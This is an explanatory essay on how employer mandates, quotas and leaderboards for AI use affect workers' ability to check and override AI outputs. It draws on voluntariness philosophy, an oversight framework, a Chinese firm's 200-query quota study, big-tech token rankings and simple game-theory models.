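# When workers cannot refuse AI tools: what happens to human oversight

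## What refusing a tool means, and what a human check needs

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an automated system and has the authority to stop it, correct it or reject its output. Hospitals, insurers and public offices rely on this oversight where a wrong output could do harm, and the EU's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. Many employers have started to require their staff to use AI tools, through quotas, performance reviews, written procedures and workloads too large to manage by hand. Often, the staff who must use a tool are also responsible for catching its mistakes. It is far from obvious that people who had no say in whether to use a tool can still notice its errors and act on them.

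Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office writes decision letters. Her office has bought an AI system that reads the file and drafts the letter. Her manager counts how many of her letters start from a draft, and the count goes into her annual review. Her name goes at the bottom of every letter, and if one of them denies somebody money they had a right to, the appeal lands on her desk. (She is an invention, and a deliberately simple one.)

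She might say no in two ways. She might refuse the tool by writing the letter herself from the file, without opening the draft. Or she might open the draft, decide that it is wrong and write something else, which is an override, a decision against one particular output. People confuse the two because both involve a human turning down a machine, but an office can allow one and forbid the other. Under a policy of "Always start from the draft, and change whatever you like", staff can override the tool but can't refuse it. "Use it if you want, but explain every departure to your supervisor" lets them refuse the tool but discourages them from overriding it.

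Pressure from employers divides in the same way. Compelled use means that a worker must use a tool because they would lose pay, promotion, standing or the job by declining. Compelled agreement means that an employer penalises a worker for departing from what the tool recommends, whether or not the worker had to use it. Compelled use is measured with a usage target, which sets an amount of use, such as queries per month. Compelled agreement is measured with an agreement target, which sets how closely the worker's decisions must match the tool's outputs. A worker who throws away every output can still hit a usage target but will miss an agreement target.

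So a complaint that workers must use a tool is not necessarily a complaint about oversight. The caseworker who must open the draft may still reject it. Research would have to show whether she does after a few months of opening drafts all day while someone counts them, and the answer could differ a lot depending on how the employer enforces use.

### How employers compel use

There are roughly five routes, and a single workplace may combine several of them.

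- The employer sets a usage target. One firm, described in *When Less Is More* (2026), set it at 200 queries a month.
- Managers weigh AI use in performance reviews, and so in raises and promotions, often without stating any number.
- A protocol makes the tool a step in the job, so that skipping it breaches procedure whatever the worker thinks of the tool.
- The workload assumes the tool. Nobody orders anyone to use it, but only people who use it can get through the day's files.
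- Colleagues compete. Use stays optional on paper, and whoever abstains looks slow next to everyone else.

Of these, protocols are the most likely to force workers to agree with the tool, since a procedure can prescribe what workers do after seeing the output as well as require them to look at it. Workloads are the hardest to see from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress and use, surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026, and one in five said that AI now handles all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to delegate to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost a job. But the finding suggests that some workers may no longer have the option of giving the task to a person instead of the tool.

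### When a choice with a bad alternative is still voluntary

None of the five routes involves force. The caseworker could resign, or take the poor review. Does she then use the tool voluntarily?

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that would suit her employer. For Nozick, having only unpleasant options does not make a choice non-voluntary. Other people's actions always narrow what a person can do, and whether this makes the person's choice non-voluntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did. A robber has no right to the wallet, so the victim does not hand it over voluntarily. An employer who decides which software the office runs, within the contract and the law, is exercising a right, so the caseworker who goes along does so voluntarily, however much she dislikes it. This view has some merit, because nearly every job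 includes tasks that the worker would drop if she could do so without penalty, and it would be strange to call all of them forced.

Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, objected in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that Nozick looked at the rights of other people when he should have looked at the options of the person choosing. Olsaretti's example is Daisy, who lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Daisy is free to leave and would like to, but she would not survive the crossing. She stays, and it seems wrong to say that she stays voluntarily. On Olsaretti's account, a choice is non-voluntary when a person makes it *because* there is no acceptable alternative. In a companion example, Wendy lives in a city ringed with electrified wire. She has no way out either, but she stays because she likes the place, so her choice is voluntary.

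Olsaretti's account is the more useful of the two for thinking about oversight. An employer's right to choose the software doesn't affect how carefully anyone reads its output. But it plausibly matters whether the reader has an alternative, or would have used the tool anyway. A programmer who loved the assistant before the mandate is in Wendy's position, since the mandate has removed an option the programmer did not want. The account also covers competition between colleagues, where, as in the desert example, no one person forces another.

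The weak spot is the word "acceptable". Olsaretti means it as an objective standard, but people will disagree about whether a lost bonus or a stalled promotion is acceptable. Under many AI mandates, the penalties for refusing fall between losing a household's only income, which is clearly unacceptable, and a raised eyebrow in a team meeting, which clearly isn't.

Whether a worker has an alternative also depends on the rest of the labour market. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reported a November 2025 survey in which one of the most common reasons workers gave for valuing AI training was that they expected few future jobs to be without AI. A worker who believes this will see little point in quitting over a mandate, because they will expect the next employer to have one too. Many people also see AI as hard to avoid outside work. In King's College London's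 *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 70% of 2,055 UK adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

### How common requirements are, and how much say workers have

The share of workers who use AI puts a rough upper limit on the share who are required to, because an enforced requirement would lead to use. When Ipsos (2026) asked employed Americans in June 2026 how often they use AI at work, 8% said several times a day, 9% daily, 12% a few times a week, 10% a few times a month, 23% rarely and 36% never. Employers could therefore be compelling at most about two in five workers to use AI with any regularity, and many of those presumably chose to use it themselves. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker reports similar figures for August 2026, with 16% of US employees using AI daily and 32% at least a few times a week.

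So American workers are not generally required to use AI. But a national average mixes roofers with programmers, so it is no guide to any one occupation. It also hides how differently the same mandate would affect different people. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* reports that in the June survey, nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. People like Wendy are probably more common among workers with a degree.

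Employers have been getting more involved, though it is hard to say how fast. In October 2024, half of US employees told Pew Research Center (2025) that their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged chatbots at work. By 2026, Gallup found that manager support was the strongest driver of widespread adoption. Employees whose managers actively supported AI use were nearly twice as likely to use it often. But "support" is ambiguous. A manager who keeps asking how the new assistant is working out may be offering help or tracking who uses it, and it is hard to tell which from a survey question.

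However, 63% of AI users sometimes choose not to use the tools, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK workers report AI change fatigue for second straight year*, which covers Henley Business School's 2026 study of 2,900 UK workers. Many mandates allow this kind of task-by-task refusal. A worker with a monthly quota can meet it on easy tasks and do the hard ones by hand.

The best numbers on how much say workers have over technology come from the American Job Quality Study, a 2025 survey of more than 18,000 working US adults that covers all new technology, including AI. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports that 12% of employees had a lot of influence over which technologies their workplace adopts and 25% had some, while 71% thought they and their coworkers should have at least some. Fifty-five per cent had less influence than they thought they should.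 That share was 61% among workers whose employers monitor them heavily with technology and 45% among those whose employers don't. This is directly relevant to usage targets, because an employer can't enforce a target for queries without counting them.

The same study found that 58% of workers with a lot of say had high job satisfaction, compared with 24% of those with none. The link may not be causal, since an employer that consults people might also treat them well in other ways. In a 2026 survey by JFF, a US nonprofit concerned with jobs and training, workers said their employers were not giving them enough training, preparation or consultation on AI.

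### What a person needs to be an effective check

A human check is a person whose job includes noticing a tool's wrong outputs and stopping or correcting them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, set out what that person needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person serves that purpose effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

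*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer who can only watch lacks it, as does one who has only what the paper calls a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where nobody takes notice of what the overseer does.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A person can be unsure about a good deal and still know enough to step in.

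*Self-control* is the ability to choose any available action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone else's interests. An overseer can meet the other three conditions and still fail because they lack motivation or have a conflicting interest.

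All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Sterz and colleagues note that the first three together are what most philosophical accounts require for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On those accounts, someone who lacks causal power, for example, is not morally responsible for an error that gets through. Organisations may blame that person anyway. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers, and a person can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure when they had little control over the system.

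Usage targets and performance reviews leave the caseworker's causal power intact, since she can still rewrite any draft, but they put her intentions at risk. Sterz and colleagues describe a role conflict in hiring, where one person must both pick the apparently best candidates and guard against unfairness in the ranking. The caseworker faces a milder conflict, because moving quickly from draft to draft raises her count, while time spent doubting a draft adds nothing to it. But using the tool may improve her epistemic access, because people learn where a tool goes wrong partly by working with it. This is the best argument for a mandate on oversight grounds, and it deserves some weight.

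A protocol threatens a worker's causal power only if it dictates her action. If it only requires her to look at the output, she can still depart from it. Some protocols fall in between, and the most common of these is probably a rule that overrides need a written justification. Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain their decisions can make overseers more attentive, but also that people who expect to file a report, and fear they have no good explanation to put in it, may let an output stand.

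The paper separates pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. By that test, a caseworker who would lose her bonus for rewriting drafts still has causal power, because the penalty affects what she wants to do rather than what she can do. This distinction becomes hard to maintain when the penalty is large enough. If she would lose her job for rewriting a draft, that option is open to her in about the same sense that the desert is open to Daisy.

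In theory, heavy workloads seem the worst problem, because they threaten nearly everything a human check needs. Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, while exhaustion weakens self-control along with the rest. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with a background in psychology or computer science were given 82 student answers that an AI had graded and told that university rules required a human to check the grades. They had 20 minutes, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. This was a design exercise with no real students waiting for marks, so it can't show how many errors such a check misses. But many real checking jobs must allow similarly little time per item.

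Competition with colleagues also leaves workers less time to check, but here they set the pace themselves. A worker who stops to check falls behind one who doesn't. This strains workers' intentions first and their epistemic access soon after.

Two slower processes sit underneath all five routes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine missed, despite evidence that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues observe that it becomes likelier the better the tool performs, because with a reliable tool it is rational to attend to something else. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a tool does the work. It eats at epistemic access, since judging a draft letter takes much the same knowledge as writing one. (A new recruit who never learned to write the letters has a related problem, but that is failing to acquire a skill and not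 losing it.)

Lacking a choice may itself affect how overseers see their position. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. These perceptions correspond closely to epistemic access and causal power, although someone can feel ignorant and still catch every error.

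### The arithmetic of a check

How much a human check is worth depends on three rates. Let *p* be the tool's error rate. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the person notices and corrects. Let *f* be the false override rate, the share of its right outputs that the person wrongly changes. Then

error rate after checking = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the errors that the check misses, and the second is the errors that it creates. The formula assumes that the person correctly fixes every error they catch, which is optimistic.

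Suppose the tool gets 5% of the caseworker's letters wrong, or 50 in every 1,000. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) She catches 60% of the wrong drafts, which leaves 20. She also spoils 1% of the 950 correct drafts, which adds 9.5, so 29.5 letters are wrong instead of 50. If some kind of pressure cuts her catch rate to 20%, she misses 40 wrong drafts and still spoils 9.5 correct ones, for a total of 49.5, so the office is paying for a check that removes half an error per 1,000 letters.

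| Tool error rate *p* | Catch rate *d* | False override rate *f* | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.95% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.39% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 4.10% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.90% |

In the third row, the attentive caseworker has a better tool, wrong only 1% of the time, but her checking adds errors because she fixes 6 letters and spoils about 10. A check reduces errors only when *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. With a 1% false override rate, she has to catch more than 19% of the errors to reduce the total if the tool errs 5% of the time, and more than 99% if it errs 1% of the time.

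This gives employers a reasonable argument for compelling workers to agree with the tool. Pressure to agree should lower both the catch rate and the false override rate, since a person who rarely overrides the tool rarely overrides it wrongly. The last two rows show the results if pressure cuts the catch rate to 20% and the false override rate to 0.1%. With the 5% tool, the final error rate is 4.10%, compared with 2.95% when the caseworker is free to override it. With the 1% tool, pressure produces fewer errors than either a free caseworker or no check at all. So whether an agreement target does harm depends a good deal on how accurate the tool is, and an employer who doesn't know *p* can't tell whether it will.

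The formula also counts every error as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a family its rent money is ten times worse than clumsily rewriting a sound letter, then catching 6 wrongful refusals far outweighs spoiling 10 sound letters, and the attentive caseworker does more good than harm even with the better tool.

Refusal also affects the calculation through *p*. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files are unusual, and the tool gets 32 of those wrong and 18 of the other 900, which is still 5% overall. If the caseworker may write the unusual letters by hand, the tool handles only the 900 ordinary files, where its error rate is 2%, and about 16 of those letters are still wrong after her check. Under compelled use, 29.5 of all 1,000 letters were wrong after her check. The right to refuse would therefore make the office's results worse only if she got 14 or more of the 100 unusual letters wrong on her own.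 This assumes that she can recognise an unusual file before seeing the draft, which takes skill that people maintain by writing letters.

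## A company that required 200 AI queries a month

A large Chinese maker of medical devices, mainly for heart disease, set a quota of 200 AI queries a month. Economists at the University of Hong Kong studied the company under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. They had the text and time of every query that staff typed, and could match these to personnel records and, for some staff, to sales. Press reports had already shown that people game usage targets, but *When Less Is More* points out that such reports can't show how much of the counted use is gaming.

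On 1 March 2025 the firm opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, in sales, research, technical support and administration. It had built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and trained it further on the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory archives. Staff typed questions into a chat window. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes. But only 14.8% of employees used it in the first month.

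On 31 March the CEO's office made AI use compulsory. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case note on the same firm, describes the terms. Everyone outside the production line had to make at least 200 "effective queries" a month, and management would check the logs. Anyone who fell below 180 got a formal warning the first time, and repeat offenders paid a fine of RMB 200. The fine was small, at about 2% of average monthly pay, and the formal warning probably worried people more.

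### How staff met the quota

By the end of April, 46% of employees had tried the assistant. By the end of June, after three months under threat of a fine, still only 59.1% had. In the average branch, only about a third of staff came within 20 queries of the target in any month. Either many employees put up with the warning and the fine, or managers didn't enforce them consistently.

Many of those who did use the assistant were plainly trying to reach the required number. Excluding employees who didn't use it at all, 12% of individual monthly totals were exactly 200 queries and 95% were no more than 220. The 95% includes everyone who fell far short, but hardly anybody went much past the target, and people who used the tool only when it helped would have no reason to stop at 200. Employees also put off many of their queries until the end of the month. Each workday in the first half accounted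 for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few workdays for 7–8%.

Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were either exact repeats of something the same employee had already asked that month or unrelated to work. The researchers used a language model to sort the queries, and its labels agreed closely with those of three human readers on a sample of 1,000. The off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether air-frying deep-sea fish destroys the omega-3.

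The true share of padding was probably higher than 31%. A repeated query with one word changed was not counted as a repeat, and the classifier labeled a product name typed on its own as clearly work-related. Some repeats must have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but that would not explain why repeats clustered near the deadline and fell when the firm lowered the target.

### What changed when the target fell to 100

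In July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100 queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as binding while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched at once, 8 switched later in the year and 15 held their staff to 200 through December.

This muddle was useful to the researchers, because it left some employees under the old target while others had the new one. They could then use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly queries per person fall from 100 to 60 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 90 over the same months in a branch that doesn't. Ten of the 40 would have gone anyway, so the lower target accounts for 30. The study does this for all the branches at once by estimating

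*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β · LowerTargetⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

where *Y* is the number of queries from employee *i* of branch *j* in month *t*. The term α absorbs whatever is constant about each employee, λ absorbs whatever affected the whole firm that month, and ε is what remains unexplained. LowerTarget is 1 if the branch has switched and 0 if it hasn't, so β is the effect of switching.

β is a causal effect only if the two groups of branches would have followed parallel trends had none of them switched. Their trends were parallel beforehand, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. With only 42 branches, these tests can miss moderately large differences, but the design is still much stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

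| Outcome, per employee per month | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Sales (salespeople only) | +7% |

Total use fell by 30% relative to the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The estimate for useful queries is less precise than it looks in the table, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14 a month to a gain of 7. When the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, the estimated loss grew to 8.7 a month and became marginally significant.

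The average also combines two opposite changes. When the target fell, employees who had been getting close to 200 made about 20 fewer useful queries a month, while everyone else made about 14 more. So the higher target had kept up some real use among the people who obeyed it, or at least some queries that looked real. Even employees who had tried the assistant before the order, and so resemble Wendy in her fenced city, had padded their counts. Once the target fell, they cut their repeated or off-task queries by about 38 a month, compared with 23 for the rest.

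The estimated 7% gain in sales comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. Its confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%, and leaving out any one branch makes little difference. But 7% is surprisingly large for sending some 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which would take less than an hour at two minutes each. When the same salesperson's results were compared from month to month, each extra query of this kind went with sales about 0.025% lower, so 28 of them would correspond to 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated gain. The quota may have hurt sales in ways that a query count misses, for example by pulling people away from customers in the last days of the month. Or the true effect may be nearer to 1%. The lower target probably did help sales, but the size of the gain is much less clear.

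### Why people do what gets counted

The management scholar Steven Kerr described this kind of mistake in 1975. The updated version of his paper, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its claims staff to pay accurately, and measured this by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they got too little but mostly kept quiet when they got too much, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also lists firms that hope for candour but reward employees for agreeing with the boss. A target for agreeing with an algorithm creates much the same incentive.

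MedTech Corp hoped that staff would work the assistant into their jobs, but it rewarded them just for typing queries. Technology companies that rank engineers by how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they use risk the same result. In simulations for *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), AI agents told to maximise tokens cost much more to run than agents told to get correct results cheaply, and did slightly worse on the tasks.

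Padding is only part of the problem, since a reward for one task can also draw effort away from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the theory, and a two-task version is enough to apply it to oversight. Let *a* be the effort that a worker puts into using the tool, which the employer counts, and *b* the effort that she puts into checking its output, which nobody counts. The employer pays α for each unit of *a*, and the effort costs her *C*(*a*, *b*). She does some checking even without a reward, because she cares about the work or would be bored otherwise. She chooses *a* and *b* to make α*a* − *C*(*a*, *b*) as large as possible, so at her best choice

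*C*ₐ = α and *C*_b = 0

where a subscript means the cost of a little more of that activity. When the employer raises α, she does more of *a*. The second condition still has to hold, so *b* must adjust along with it:

d*b*/d*a* = −*C*ₐ_b / *C*_bb

The bottom term is positive because each further bit of checking is more tiring than the last. The direction of the effect therefore depends on *C*ₐ_b, which measures how much harder checking becomes when she uses the tool more. If using the tool and checking compete for the same hours, *C*ₐ_b is positive, and she checks less as the reward for use rises. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on this case. They conclude that the harder the neglected task is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and that sometimes a fixed wage alone is best. But if using the tool teaches her where it goes wrong, *C*ₐ_b could be negative, and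 a usage target would then lead her to check more. The theory doesn't determine which case holds in a given office.

A field experiment in five Chinese electronics and clock factories shows how large the effect can be when the tasks do compete. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) offered 126 workers a quantity bonus of roughly 40% of base pay and secretly hired inspectors to trace each defect to the person who made it. Output rose by 25.6% and the defect rate by 61.3%. The journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), reports a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat-rate pay, whose defect rate had roughly doubled in the 2013 analysis.

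Salaried office staff are closer to the flat-rate group, which is a bad sign for usage targets. But the bonus was many times larger than MedTech Corp's fine, and the factory workers believed that nobody could trace a faulty clock to them, whereas the caseworker's letters carry her signature.

### The case for making people start

Even with the padding, the order got people to open the assistant. In April, 31.2% of employees used it for the first time. The order applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have tried it anyway. Still, take-up is unlikely to have tripled in a month without the order.

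People may put off using a useful tool simply because it takes effort to learn. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, lists what a worker has to learn first: how to write effective prompts, evaluate the outputs and fit the tool into existing work. Each worker has to make this effort at the start, while the benefits come later and are uncertain, so a busy worker can reasonably keep putting it off. A requirement to use the tool ends the delay. It may also help oversight, since employees who have never seen the tool's output haven't begun to learn where it goes wrong.

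But this argument supports making people start using the assistant, not requiring 200 queries a month. Requiring them to try it on ten real tasks might have overcome the same inertia. First-time use rose for a while when branches moved to the lower target, so the extra 100 queries apparently weren't bringing in new users.

Employers can also increase AI use by less forceful means. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and found that encouragement, in-house chatbots and training increased adoption and narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. No MedTech Corp branch got training instead of a quota, so the company's experience can't show that the fine was necessary.

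### What the query logs leave out

The researchers counted queries and sales. They did not observe whether employees used the answers, how many answers were wrong or how many errors anyone caught, so the study gives no catch rate for the assistant's errors. In one example of a work query, a complaints specialist asks for the first steps to take after a foreign customer reports that a batch of a drug ingredient is the wrong colour, and a wrong answer could do harm.

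The company required workers to use AI but not to accept its answers, so everyone could still reject an output. The junk queries were safe in one respect, since workers couldn't be misled by answers they didn't read. Any damage to oversight would have come from the time those queries took, or from careless reading of the answers to real questions.

But padding queries to meet a usage target distorts the employer's estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Suppose staff report 35 wrong answers in a month with 1,000 queries. The error rate looks like 3.5%. If 310 of those queries were padding and nobody read the answers, the rate among the other 690 is 5.1%. The employer needs a decent estimate of that rate to judge whether a human check is worth its cost.

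Query counts also can't show why someone lets an error pass. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a feature on compulsory AI use from the Chinese business site Huxiu, quotes an unnamed employee who deliberately leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected, for fear of losing the job once the AI has learned to do it. This is a single anonymous remark, and nobody knows how common the attitude is. But this employee, who has the knowledge and power to correct the tool and lacks only the intention, could easily have a perfect usage record.

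Staff at MedTech Corp got the policy corrected. They told their branches that 200 queries a month took too much time, the branches told headquarters, and headquarters halved the target without checking the logs, which would have exposed the padding. The complaints were about workload, not wrong answers, so they aren't evidence that people were catching errors. They do show that employees who couldn't refuse the tool could still change the terms of its use. Some branches kept the old target, though, and the assistant's screen there displayed each person's running query count but not the new, lower target.

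## Software engineers ranked by their use of AI

Software companies can count much more than the queries MedTech Corp counted, because engineers do nearly all their work on systems that already log it. In 2025 and 2026, several of the largest companies used those logs to compare engineers by how much AI they used. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from leaked messages and anonymous staff, and the companies dispute some of it.

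### What the companies counted

Meta told its employees in 2025 to start documenting their "AI-driven impact". According to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026), which drew mostly on other outlets' reports of internal information, AI use now influences promotions and bonuses at Meta, managers have dashboards of adoption across teams, and staff can earn badges for AI milestones in an internal game. But a Meta spokesperson said in IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* that the company bases reviews on the "impact generated by these tools", not on AI usage. The two policies may differ little in practice, because if a review credits impact that comes from AI tools, an engineer who does equally good work by hand could get less credit, even if nobody checks how many tokens she used.

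Meta's best-known ranking, a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, was unofficial. An employee built it and took it down two days after news of it broke. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had not asked for this, and that the company has a separate official dashboard of engineers' token use. The leaderboard covered about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each. According to Huxiu, the top user used 281 billion, which averages about 108,000 tokens a second. Much of that was presumably text that AI agents read and reread rather than code waiting for a reviewer, but nobody could have followed what those agents were doing.

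At Google, the public statements and the leaks conflict more directly. A Google spokesperson denied in 2025 that AI use counted in performance reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. Business Insider later reported, according to People Matters, that Google had added AI use to some engineers' job requirements and had told some employees that it would count in their reviews. Google may have changed its policy in between, or managers may have gone beyond it.

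Chinese companies have been blunter. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large models, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. The other examples in Huxiu's feature come mostly from staff. Tencent employees described internal rankings of token use, and a former NetEase contractor said managers called in people who had used few AI credits. At an internet company in Shenzhen, one department requires each programmer to generate more than 80% of their code with AI. The department checks every quarter, and a programmer who falls short may get a worse performance rating.

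Token targets and targets for the share of AI-written code affect oversight differently. An engineer who rejects an output and asks for another uses more tokens, so a token target doesn't discourage overrides, but a required share of AI-written code does. Suppose a programmer has 1,000 lines of code, 900 of them from the AI, and finds that a 150-line function the AI wrote is wrong. If she rewrites it by hand, the AI's share falls from 90% to 75%, and she misses the 80% target because she corrected an error. She could ask the AI to fix the function instead, which keeps her above the target but helps the product only if the AI gets it right. So although the Shenzhen rule looks like a usage target, it also partly rewards engineers for accepting what the AI writes.

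### How Amazon's leaderboard ended

Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees climbed it by giving AI agents pointless tasks. One told 404 Media that they cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Fortune reported in May 2026 that several employees worried managers were watching their token counts, although Amazon had told staff the counts would not affect their reviews. The company shut KiroRank down on 29 May, according to Fortune.

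Amazon's explanations for shutting down the leaderboard don't fit together very well. The company officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. But a spokesperson quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* described it as an employees' beta project that the company never formally approved. The spokesperson added that Amazon neither requires teams to use AI tools nor tracks employees' use as a performance metric. Employees suspected the real reasons for the shutdown were the cheating and the computing bill.

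A memo that Amazon published to its engineers in October 2026 gives reason to doubt this last assurance. Amazon's leaders called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" and warned against turning them into targets, but they also considered it appropriate for engineers to use these measures when thinking about their careers. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that Amazon did not say whether the measures affect formal reviews. Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

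The memo does offer a way to refuse. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, under the memo, engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools should treat this as "a finding, not a failing", document the reasons and bring them to their manager. This is an improvement on a quota, because an engineer who reports where the tool fails gives the company information that padded logs would hide. But only engineers who refuse have to write an explanation, and Amazon has asked managers to find out why the lowest tenth of users use AI so little. Some engineers will probably find it easier to just use the tool.

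### Two engineers and a bonus for speed

Colleagues can pressure each other even when managers are not involved. An Amazon employee told Big Technology that if they didn't use AI for their documents and their teammates did, they would end up in the company's performance management system for failing to keep up. A two-person game shows how such competition can gradually reduce checking.

Ana and Ben work on the same product, and each can review AI-written code carefully or hastily. The faster engineer wins a bonus worth 6, and they split it if they tie. Each engineer who reviews hastily causes outages and repairs that lower each engineer's result by 2. The table gives Ana's result first and Ben's second.

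| | Ben is careful | Ben is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is careful | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Ana is hasty | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Ben takes care, Ana gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If Ben hurries, she gets −1 by hurrying and −2 by taking care. Hurrying gets her 1 more whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. So they both hurry and get −1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Their employer offered a prize for speed, but nobody ordered them to skip anything.

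More generally, let the bonus be *B* and the damage that one hasty engineer does to each of them be *c*. By hurrying, an engineer gains *B*/2 and loses *c*, so haste pays whenever

*B*/2 > *c*

This condition doesn't include the damage to the colleague or to customers. An engineer at a large company may personally feel very little of the harm from an outage, so even a small bonus could change their decision.

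A rule requiring both engineers to review carefully can change the result. If breaking it reduces an engineer's payoff by more than 1, careful review becomes the better choice. Both should welcome the rule, since it raises each engineer's payoff from −1 to 3. But the rule is hard to enforce because an approval after an hour's reading looks the same in the log as one after ten seconds.

The employer could instead reward faults found. An extra payment of more than 1 for careful review is enough, but if a careful reviewer finds a fault only one time in five, the payment per fault must exceed 5. Large payments per fault would tempt reviewers to object to sound code, which would raise the false override rate.

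Repeated dealings help too. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that Ana and Ben compete again, and that each stays careful until the other hurries, then hurries from that point on. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − δ) to Ana in total. If she hurries, she gets 4 once and −1 in every later round, for a total of 4 − δ/(1 − δ). Care is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 − δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/5

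The threat requires only a one-in-five chance that Ana and Ben will meet again. But it works only if Ana can see whether Ben was careful, and a leaderboard of tokens or finished changes doesn't show that. Layoffs and reorganisations also lower δ. The numbers are invented, and many engineers would review properly out of pride in their work. The game shows only that the bonus discourages careful review.

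### Code review under heavier loads

At most software companies, an engineer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. The reviewer can reject it or ask for changes, and so has plenty of causal power, but time is scarcer. According to The Stack, Alphabet's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that agents write about half of the company's code. People still have to decide what to do with that code.

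*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It follows a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review now covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed were increasingly approving changes without comment.

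An approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found no problems. But if a reviewer has eight hours a week for pull requests, going from 20 to 40 of them cuts the time for each from 24 minutes to 12. At this company, the added pull requests were also larger.

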